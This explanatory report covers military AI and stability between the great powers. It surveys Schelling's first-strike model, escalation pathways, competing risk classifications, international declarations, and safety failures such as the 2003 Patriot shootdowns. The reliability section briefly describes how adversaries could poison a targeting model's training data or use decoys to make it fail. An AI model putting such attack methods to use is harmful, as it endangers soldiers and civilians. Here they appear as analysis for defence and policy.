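# Five Categories of Concern about Military AI, and Which of Them Bear Most on Stability between Great Powers

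## Military AI and strategic stability: the background

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task, from ordering spare parts and reading satellite images to guiding weapons and advising commanders. Some of its dangers are mainly to soldiers and civilians already in a war. Others could help start a war or make one worse, and a war between any two of the United States, China and Russia might become nuclear. Telling these dangers apart requires some terms from computing and more from nuclear strategy.

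### What military AI is

Artificial intelligence has no settled definition. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing hold an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In a glossary published by Brookings (2024), the American side defines AI broadly as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. What people count as AI also changes over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, recounts that people once thought a computer would have to be intelligent to beat humans at chess, but when one did, they called it a program.

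AI is more like electricity than a missile, a comparison made by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that people debating AI should name particular systems and avoid the general term where they can. A missile has a range and a warhead, and a rival can count the silos, but much the same image-recognition program can look for cracks in an aircraft wing or missile launchers in a forest. What an army gains from the program also depends on training, doctrine and routine, as Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out, so two armies with the same software may pose quite different threats. States also disagree about which uses are military. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, found that some governments count policing, border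 control and disaster relief as military uses, while others count only battlefield uses.

Most of the AI systems that matter for war and peace fall into four kinds. One is analysis software, which turns raw data into information a person can use. For example, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media, and identifies vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain. Ukrainian forces have used it against Russia.

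A decision-support system recommends an action, but a person formally makes the decision. Israel's Gospel processes drone footage, intercepted messages and patterns of movement, then proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Analysis software is similar, and Wood and colleagues class both as decision support, but a recommendation narrows the person's choice in a way that a labelled map does not.

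An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which seeks out and destroys radars, is an old example, so autonomy does not depend on recent advances in AI. Newer weapons add software that has learned from examples. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for instance, can recognise its targets from images.

General-purpose language models learn from very large bodies of text and can answer questions, summarise documents or write code on almost any subject. The US Department of War opened GenAI.mil, a platform for using such models, to its staff in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. These models are not designed for a single military task, so it is hard to predict what officers will ask them to do.

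### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by the person's place in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act without that person's approval. Israel describes Gospel this way, saying that an operator must approve any destructive action. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. For example, a human supervisor sat on board when the German firm Helsing let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in a test of air combat against a piloted Gripen. A person is out of the loop if the system acts and no one can intervene. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers both of the last two arrangements, so one cannot tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anybody can call off the attack.

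A drone can begin a flight with a human in the loop and finish it without one. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that takes over targeting in the "last mile" of an attack if Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee much judgement. The Brookings glossary describes a more demanding standard, "meaningful human control", under which operators must make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for control. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is in the loop but fails this standard. The difference matters for promises such as the 2022 American one to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use.

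### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or to race for an advantage in arms. Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability concerns the temptation to build up forces beforehand. The term "stability" came from physics, as the economist Thomas Schelling recalled in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). In physics, a stable equilibrium is one that recovers from a disturbance. By the late 1950s, American analysts had begun to worry that their bombers might not survive a Soviet surprise attack, in which case the threat to retaliate with them would do little to deter one.

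When two gunfighters in a Western face each other, either can kill the other, so whoever draws first lives, and each has a reason to draw merely because the other might. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), put this logic into a small model that also fits two nuclear states. Each state scores 1 if there is no war, h if it attacks by surprise while the other waits, −h if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Each puts the probability that the other will attack at P. Waiting then has an expected value of (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking has one of (1 − P)h, so waiting is better as long as P is less than 1 − h.

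If the forces on both sides are vulnerable, a surprise attack comes close to outright victory. At h = 0.9, a state that sees more than a 10 per cent chance of being attacked does better to attack. Its rival can make the same calculation, so fairly mild suspicion on one side gives both a reason to attack. If the missiles are instead in submarines that the enemy cannot find, the victim can always hit back, a surprise attack gains little, and h drops to, say, 0.1. A state would then do better to attack only if it put the chance of being attacked above 90 per cent, and at h = 0 only if it were certain. The model is crude, since it treats the loss from a surprise attack as the mirror image of the gain, which is hardly true of nuclear war. But the direction of the result does not depend on that assumption: the less a first strike can achieve, the more suspicious a state can be of its rival before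 it has reason to attack.

Survivable forces also give a state time to check a warning of attack. Every warning system can raise false alarms or miss real attacks, and a state that fears losing its weapons will require less evidence before launching them than one that knows its submarines are safe.

The size of the arsenals also matters, and larger ones can be more stable. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400 and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. The larger the two arsenals, the harder it is for either side to gain the upper hand by cheating. Schelling thought the example much too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, and it leaves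 out how the other side might interpret a build-up.

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, takes up that problem in a chapter of the Colby and Gerson volume, where he treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as the same fear acting over different lengths of time. A state that fears for its weapons may put them on alert within hours or days, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister, Lin Biao, expected a Soviet nuclear attack. Over months it may move existing weapons, as the Soviet Union did in 1962 when Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba after learning that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. Over years it builds new weapons, and its rival may mistake the build-up for preparation to attack.

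Acton counts non-nuclear weapons among the threats, including conventional missiles accurate enough to destroy launchers, and defences that could shoot down any surviving missiles. Software that helped a state find hidden launchers would belong on the same list, and it would harm stability by working as intended.

### A disputed term

Strategic stability has never had one agreed meaning. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the talks on New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, observed that people use the term to mean the absence of incentives to strike first or build up forces, the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, or peaceful relations in general. According to Acton, American officials mostly use the narrowest sense, Russian officials extend it to conventional forces, and many Chinese writers doubt that it applies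 to two countries as unequal as China and the United States. The definition in the American glossary for the Tsinghua dialogue is broader than Acton would like because it covers incentives to use military force of any kind.

*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), avoids the phrase "strategic stability" because it has many competing definitions. It uses "strategic risks" instead, to mean increased risks of armed conflict or of the threat of nuclear war between the United States and China. That broader term suits a survey of everything that might go wrong, but "strategic stability" in its narrow sense is better for asking which uses of AI make war more likely, because it describes how a war can start. Political conflict brings states to the brink of war, and crisis instability may then push them into it. The concept does not explain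 all wars, and its defenders never claimed that it did.

States do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a historical essay, recalls that Schelling, who was writing on arms control at about the time, advised President Kennedy in 1961 to plan for nuclear strikes as signals of resolve in the crisis over Berlin. The United States had promised to defend allies against stronger conventional forces, and that promise seemed more credible if Moscow feared that events might get out of control. Some American strategists still hold that an enemy who fears a disarming strike will behave more cautiously. If they are right, some loss of crisis stability may be worth accepting, and a government that agrees with them will not give up a new tracking system because critics call it destabilising.

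### How conflicts escalate

A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope and crosses a line that at least one participant considers important. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), a study of AI and Russian deterrence, distinguishes three ways this happens.

Deliberate escalation occurs when a state chooses to escalate. For example, a state losing a conventional war might fire one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate act crosses a line it did not know the other had drawn. An air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots, unaware that the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody ordered, such as a software fault that sends a drone into a foreign warship.

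AI could contribute to accidental, deliberate and inadvertent escalation. Poor training data may cause an accident, and a program that recommends a show of force may push a leader who is short of time towards deliberate escalation. Zatsepina worries most about inadvertent escalation, because a system may work as its makers intended and still misread a signal. Better engineering would prevent some accidents but do little to prevent inadvertent escalation.

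The distinctions are also harder to draw in practice, because the captain of the warship cannot see whether the drone malfunctioned or followed orders. The American experts in the Brookings dialogue group inadvertent and accidental escalation together as "unintentional". They count this uncertainty as part of what they call an out-of-control AI-powered military crisis, in which governments can no longer judge whether the other side is acting intentionally.

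### The nuclear setting in 2026

Any such crisis would now take place under fewer agreed limits than at any time in decades. New START, which capped the weapons the United States and Russia could deploy on missiles, bombers and submarines, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year, though without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not reply to the offer before the deadline, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists.

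China was never a party to New START. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the US defence department puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, nearly three times the figure for 2020, and expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. In July 2026 China tested a missile over the Pacific, its third such test since the 1980s. American concern about China's build-up was one of the obstacles to extending the treaty, together with Russia's war in Ukraine. American planners may think a force sufficient against Russia but too small against Russia and China together, and whatever they build in response will seem too large to Moscow and Beijing. The missile defences that Trump announced in January 2025, now called Golden Dome, raise the older worry that a shield could stop whatever missiles survived a first strike.

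Diplomacy has done little to counter this. Perry World House notes that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. In September the Kremlin called arms talks with Washington long overdue, and Trump argued for including China, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Their leaders met in Shenzhen the following week and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains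 Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

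## How analysts sort the risks of military AI

Analysts often group the dangers of military AI under five headings: safety and reliability, high-risk contexts, transparency of doctrine, compliance with international law, and proliferation. The list has no known originator, and many other schemes exist. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the British government, found no comprehensive or generally accepted scheme in the literature. The five headings are therefore a working classification, worth keeping as long as it separates problems that need separate treatment.

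### Five questions

| Category | Question | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Does the system do what its users expect? | A property of the system, together with the people who operate it |
| High-risk contexts | Where do armed forces use it, and could an error there, or a rival's reaction to success, lead to catastrophe? | A place of use |
| Transparency of doctrine | Do other states know how its owner will use it? | A state of knowledge |
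| Compliance with international law | Is the use lawful? | Conduct, measured against a legal standard |
| Proliferation | Who else has it, or soon will? | A distribution |

The categories cover different kinds of problems, so a system can do well on one and badly on another. Engineers can study reliability on a test range, but they will not learn much there about context, which depends on how the system is used. A program that sorts satellite pictures may make the same proportion of mistakes when it counts lorries as when it looks for missile launches, but a false alarm about missiles could start a nuclear war. A government can improve transparency by publishing a document, without changing the system's code. Proliferation can get worse even if every copy of a system works well and every owner obeys the law.

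Reducing one category of concern can worsen another. A more reliable program for finding hidden missiles is a greater threat to the state that hid them, which is why the definition of a high-risk context includes how a rival would react if the system worked. Openness can also create risk, since a navy that explains exactly how its drones behave tells an enemy how to fool them.

### One collision, five headings

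Suppose two states claim the same stretch of sea. One patrols it with an armed, uncrewed boat that steers itself, and the other with an ordinary patrol vessel. The uncrewed boat rams the patrol vessel and two sailors drown, though neither side has fired a shot.

An engineer will want to know whether the boat did what its navy expected. Its software may have misjudged a sharp turn because it had learned mainly from merchant ships, which hold a steady course. Or the boat may have correctly followed its instructions to hold course inside the claimed waters. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes this kind of failure well. A human captain ordered to defend the country's claims without starting a war can work out what that means when another ship cuts across the bow. An autonomous boat follows its programming even where the instructions have stopped making sense, so it may pass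 all its tests and still produce a result that nobody wanted.

The harm depends as much on where a fault happens as on the fault itself. The same error would dent a pier in the navy's home harbour but kill foreign sailors in disputed water, where the two governments already suspect each other. According to CNAS, uncrewed vehicles have played a part in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that using increasingly autonomous boats to deceive an opponent could be destabilising in waters as heavily militarised as the South China Sea.

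The government that lost the sailors must then decide whether the incident was a signal or an accident. If the boat's owner had told other navies that its uncrewed craft keep half a mile from any crewed ship, a malfunction would be a plausible explanation. Without that notice, the government would have little evidence against the worst interpretation. Governments have never known for certain whether a foreign captain was following orders, but with an uncrewed boat there may be no human intention to discover.

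Lawyers will have to settle which law applies before they can say whether anyone broke it. International humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and a peacetime collision between two states' vessels may not qualify. The rules for avoiding collisions at sea and the UN Charter's ban on the use of force are more likely starting points, though it is unclear whether an unintended ramming counts as a use of force. Politicians will call the ramming illegal by that evening, while a considered legal answer might take months.

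Proliferation makes it harder to identify who is responsible for an incident. If four navies, a coastguard and an insurgent group in the same region all own AI-controlled boats with the same hull and software, a state harmed by one of them may blame the wrong party. More boats also mean more encounters, and so more chances for a rare fault to occur.

Some of these problems disappear if the story changes slightly. If an admiral ordered the ramming, the boat worked as intended, but the legal problem is much worse. If the boat failed and its owner could prove it within the hour, the affair might end in an apology and compensation. In this example, the danger of war depends mostly on where the collision happened and what the injured government believes about it, but one hypothetical case is not enough to generalise from.

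### Failure, success and incentives

An older scheme divides the risks of AI, both civilian and military, into accidents, in which a system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person causes harm by using a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both classes direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to careless engineers and malicious users. They added a third class, structural risk, in which a technology changes circumstances in ways that put pressure on even competent and well-meaning leaders to make dangerous choices.

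Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped cause the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Their nuclear example is a state whose hidden missiles and submarines are no longer safe. They add that a war begun out of fear of losing these weapons need not involve any AI.

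Structure can also help cause what looks like a plain accident. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The invented boat might have a similar history if its navy had cut the trials short because the rival's boats were already at sea.

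The five-part list has no heading for competitive pressure. It appears under safety as a reason for poor testing and under high-risk contexts as a reason to strike early, and a reader who takes each heading separately may not notice that the two are related. The term "structural risk" does cover competitive pressure, but it is so broad that it also covers nearly everything in the theory of strategic stability. It does not distinguish a government that fears its rival's satellites from one that is alarmed because its rival will not explain what the satellites are for. The three classes also overlap, since the Uber crash belongs in at least two of them.

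In its 2021 report, CNAS similarly distinguished the risks of AI failing from the risks of AI working correctly. It divided the risks to international stability into those from AI's effect on the character of warfare, the limits of the technology, and particular missions. The limits correspond closely to safety and reliability. For example, machine learning needs a great deal of data, and there is very little on nuclear attacks. A military that fears falling behind may also skimp on testing, and its rivals may then do the same. The missions correspond to high-risk contexts, above all nuclear operations, where a system could perform correctly and still be dangerous.

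The character of warfare has no counterpart among the five headings. CNAS was worried about speed. Some American writers use the word "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity", for fighting so fast that commanders must hand control to machines to keep up. Leaders could then lose the ability to limit or end a war. This risk can be filed under high-risk contexts, but it would come from many armed forces automating many tasks at once rather than from any one task. In 2021 it was a hypothesis, and CNAS described actual military adoption as limited and incremental.

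CNAS also acknowledged that AI might reduce the danger. Software makes military strength harder to judge from outside, but better analysis of intelligence could give governments a more accurate picture of each other's forces and of how a war would go, which might prevent some wars. Such benefits don't fit easily in a list of concerns. The CNAS scheme also has no group for law or proliferation. CNAS chose problems that rivals have a common interest in solving because it was laying the groundwork for proposals on confidence-building measures.

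### Causes, consequences and points of view

Puscas's *AI and International Security*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2023, has a different list for much the same purpose. It separates risks of the technology from risks to global security. The technology group covers safety, cybersecurity, and the interaction between people and machines. The global security group covers miscalculation, escalation, and proliferation.

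The technology cluster improves on the five-part list by separating three problems that the list groups under "safety and reliability." A self-steering boat might ram a ship because its vision system is poor. It might also do so with a good vision system if a hacker sent it false positions, or if its supervisor had watched it avoid a hundred ships and stopped paying attention (automation bias). The collisions would look the same, but the navy would need a better model to address the first problem, better network security for the second and better training for the third.

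The technology cluster consists of causes and the other cluster largely of consequences, so a single malfunction is likely to appear in both. Puscas acknowledges that a system lacking robustness can quickly lead to miscalculation and escalation, and that the boundaries between categories are not always clear-cut. The scheme also has no separate category for law, because it defines risk as whatever makes armed conflict more likely or otherwise damages international security. An unlawful attack on a village in a war that has already begun may do neither, but it is still a reason to worry about military AI.

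Other schemes do include legal risks. Puscas describes one that RAND proposed in 2020, which sorts risks into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. Another, by two British research centres, sorts them by stage in a system's life, from design and training to use and eventual spread. This helps officials who want to know when to step in, but it groups very different dangers together if they arise at the same stage.

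A classification can also reflect a national point of view. In its 2023 report on the United States and China, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) named five pathways by which military AI could increase the risk of conflict between the two. Four are areas of military activity: decision-making and information; uncrewed autonomous systems; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; and command, control and communications. These help analysts work out how a particular crisis might go, such as one involving an uncrewed boat. The remaining pathway is a series of improvements that together give China a military advantage. CNAS counted that advantage as a danger and recommended that the United States build up its own military AI to stay ahead. A Chinese analyst using the same scheme would presumably treat an American advantage as the danger and leave the other four pathways unchanged.

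The five-part list leaves out the danger of falling behind a rival. A defence ministry can reasonably fear losing an advantage, but negotiators can do much more about the fear of a malfunction, because both sides would be glad to prevent one. The omission makes the list easier to use between rivals but somewhat less realistic about what drives them.

RAND Europe's scheme centres on national advantage. Black and colleagues ask how AI changes what a state could achieve, and then how well the state turns that potential into results. They also consider the effects on the international system, the differences between superpowers, medium powers, small states and armed groups, and relations ranging from alliance-building to nuclear war. They include opportunities as well as risks. They developed the scheme in four weeks, drawing on about 200 publications and interviews with more than 50 officials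 and experts, and offer it as a starting point.

Black and colleagues prioritise some dangers that fit awkwardly under the five headings. One is information manipulation, such as a faked video that misleads leaders during a crisis. Another is the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Their more familiar priorities are armed groups gaining new capabilities, in the worst case biological weapons, and the linked effects of AI on the balance between attack and defence, on escalation and on nuclear deterrence. They also grade the risks by severity, but stress that the uncertainty is deep and that the grading should change as evidence improves. They give malfunctions little attention because they treat AI safety as a general problem and concentrate on specifically military and strategic risks.

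The five-part list is less theoretical than these schemes and has no obvious place for the speed of war, faked videos or competitive pressure. But it raises questions that different groups of people can act on. Engineers and operators can improve reliability, commanders decide where to use a system, diplomats explain it to rivals, lawyers review it, and export officials have some influence over who buys it. This is a considerable advantage for anyone who wants to know what to do about a danger as well as how bad it is.

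### What governments put on their lists

In 2025 UNIDIR held consultations for five regions, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and asked states what risks they saw in military AI. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) groups their answers under nine headings. Four resemble members of the five-part list: the characteristics of AI systems, nuclear risks and escalation, legal compliance, and proliferation to armed groups. The rest are operational risks, cyber and data risks, threats to critical infrastructure, societal and environmental harm, and limited capacity. The remaining member of the five-part list, ignorance of a rival's intentions, has no heading of its own, but it underlies the calls for confidence-building measures, which came up in connection with the lack of trust in South Asia.

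Regions ranked the risks differently. Several states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons, while African states concentrated on armed groups. Some participants from Latin America and the Caribbean pointed out that their region has no wars between states and that their armies mostly do other work, such as building airports. Several states there also objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity". These differences reflect the states' circumstances more than their analysis. A government that faces an insurgency and has no nuclear neighbour is right to put proliferation first, but its ranking is of little use in judging what threatens peace between the United States, China and Russia.

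Many states also worried about their own limited capacity. They lack money, expertise and digital infrastructure, and may come to depend on imported systems that do not suit local conditions. The same governments want AI for their own forces but fear its proliferation to the groups they are fighting. These aims are hard to reconcile because much of the technology is commercial software that either side could buy.

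Lists drawn up by people outside government look different again. In March 2024, UNIDIR and Microsoft brought together experts from industry, universities and civil society, among others, to choose priorities. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Afina and Persi Paoli, lists the six they chose: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, the management of systems over their whole life, and destabilisation. Destabilisation is the only danger on the list, and the other five are mostly work that should be done.

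The risks governments fear may differ from the ones they promise to address. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Its ten measures, lettered A to J, are spread very unevenly across the five categories.

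Seven of the ten measures, D to J, broadly concern safety and reliability. Under these, states should minimise unintended bias, take appropriate care, use methods that their own defence staff can audit, train operators to resist automation bias, give each system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it misbehaves. Measure B covers law, including legal reviews. Measure C comes closest to addressing high-risk contexts by calling for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications", which include but are not limited to weapons. The phrase could cover nuclear command, but the text never mentions nuclear weapons. Measure A commits states to adopting the principles.

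None of the ten measures deals with transparency towards rivals. Measure F uses the word "transparent", but only about letting a state's own personnel see inside the system. In a separate list of undertakings, endorsing states agree to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Neither list covers proliferation.

A state can test its own systems and review their legality by itself, and it has good reason to, since commanders do not want weapons that fail. Transparency is worth more if the rival reciprocates, and limits on proliferation fail if one large supplier keeps selling. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, many structural risks require action by more than one state. The number of measures addressing a risk therefore probably reflects how easily states can make promises about it, and is a poor guide to how great the danger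 is.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry set up in 2023, was freer to ask for more because its members did not speak for governments. Its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, examines AI in three settings: international peace and security, armed conflict, and activities beyond armed conflict. The report makes five core recommendations. Two are familiar calls for respect for law and ethics, and for national policies on testing, training and human responsibility. Two would create a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts to spread knowledge. The fifth is that states should agree, "at a legally binding level", to keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control. The commission weakened this somewhat by allowing states to pursue it through national policy declarations, which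 would not ordinarily bind other states.

The commission grew out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and governments had a chance to take up its advice at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM 2026), recognises the risks of "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" and is broader than the American declaration. It calls for legal reviews and for testing tied to defined uses. It also suggests voluntary confidence-building measures, such as sharing national policies, visiting each other's facilities and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis. The document is mixed on the spread of AI, encouraging technology cooperation with developing countries while warning that terrorists might tamper with data.

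It has no clause on nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the states left out three of the commission's five core recommendations: the one on nuclear weapons, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. RSIS was not surprised by the nuclear omission, since nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on how they deploy their weapons. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

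Support for the summit texts has also fallen, especially among the great powers. By the commission's count, 58 states endorsed the 2023 Hague text and 63 endorsed the 2024 Seoul text. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks after the 2026 summit in A Coruña, which 85 states attended. China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text, only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and neither endorsed the 2026 text. Disputes unrelated to AI may explain part of the decline. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

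A few more states have joined since, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45. Only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom among them have nuclear weapons. China, India, Russia and the United States are not on the list.

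## Safety and reliability: whether the system does what its users expect

Most of the measures in the American declaration on military AI concern safety and reliability. These commitments are hard to keep, partly because "the system" includes the people who operate it. The software can fail, and so can the operators. Even when the software is sound and the crew is competent, a mismatch between what the crew expects and what the software does can kill someone.

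### Reliability, robustness, safety and security

A system is reliable if it does its task consistently in the conditions its makers intended. Boulanin (2025) observed in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that language models frequently "hallucinate", or give false answers, and that nobody had a robust way to measure how likely a model was to do so.

A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which in 2016 failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who was watching a film and had ignored several alerts, died in the collision.

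A system is safe if it does no unacceptable harm, whether or not it is working properly, so a reliable system can still be unsafe. For example, an emergency system in Hawaii once warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile when there was none. The equipment sent the alert the operator had selected, but the menu did not clearly separate the options.

A system is secure if it withstands attempts to make it fail. An enemy might, for instance, slip misleading images into a targeting program's training data.

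Evidence that a system has one of these properties may be only weak evidence that it has the others. A thousand hours of faultless operation suggest that a drone is reliable, but they are little evidence of robustness if the weather was always fine, and no evidence of security if nobody was attacking the drone. The AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, argues that nobody can evaluate such systems in the abstract, and that a system is "fit for use" only if it meets stated thresholds for a particular task in a particular setting. A claim that a system is 95 per cent accurate therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the setting.

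### How the software fails

A program that learns from examples adjusts itself until its answers match them. This process does not prepare it for anything the examples leave out, so its performance may collapse after a change in conditions that a person would barely notice. Engineers call this brittleness. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

A weapon trained on data from many climates can still become unreliable in those where it isn't tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained this way but tested only in temperate Europe. After each trial, the engineers keep the adjustments that improve the result. These adjustments gradually fit the model to Europe and make it worse in the tropics, even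 though its training data included tropical scenes. Because engineers can only partly see how the model reaches its answers, they may not discover the problem until someone uses the weapon in the tropics.

Armed forces also have the least data on some of the events they most want to recognise, because those events are rare. A program meant to detect a nuclear attack, for instance, would have to learn from simulations, which contain only what their makers thought of. Generative AI can produce artificial training pictures, such as images of targets in poor light, but specialists disagree about how useful they are. Boulanin notes that in some experiments synthetic data made models worse.

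An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. Decoys and false signals mislead a system while it is in use, whereas data poisoning corrupts what it learns from in training. Boulanin sees a particular weakness in models trained largely on material from the internet, where almost anyone can publish. Unlike an accident, a deliberate failure can be timed, and an attacker who has found a weakness has good reason to save it for a conflict. A good record in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that a system will be reliable in war.

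Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose two human lookouts each miss one aircraft in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. Both will miss the same aircraft about once in 10,000. Two copies of one program, given the same picture, will both miss it once in a hundred, and adding a third copy would not help. A fleet of identical drones can therefore fail all at once, and an enemy who learns to fool one can fool the rest. But a single update can also correct them all.

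Generative models can also misinterpret orders. Armed forces would like to direct robots in ordinary speech, with a model turning the commander's words into code. Boulanin warns that a model might get the meaning wrong and send a weapon into enemy territory that the commander wanted it to avoid. The same technology might introduce this kind of failure while making weapons less brittle, since a model with broad general knowledge could handle unexpected situations better.

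Two systems that behave acceptably on their own may also behave badly when they interact. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an AI system patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. A similar system on the other side may respond to that fire in the same way. Neither government can test the combination in advance, because each keeps its software secret. Similar trouble has occurred even within one country's forces. According to FlightGlobal (2004), an American F-16 fired on the radar of an American Patriot air defence battery during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after the battery had targeted the aircraft.

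### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft in that war, killing three people. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the crew authorise the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless they stop it. Its automation was older than today's machine learning, but the problems between crew and computer are much the same.

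In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) gives an insider's account, having worked on Patriot as a US Army psychologist for more than 35 years. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was designed for the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when leaders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot operates in the lower sky, which is crowded, often with friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot gained a reputation for success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect.

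On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, although the battery's crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed, most likely because of a power fault that did not show in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all the coalition's aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a limited view of what else was in the air.

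The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the routes that planners had given returning aircraft. It also found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

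Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a shot. On 2 April, interference produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The standby precaution had contributed to a launch that the officer had not decided to make. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

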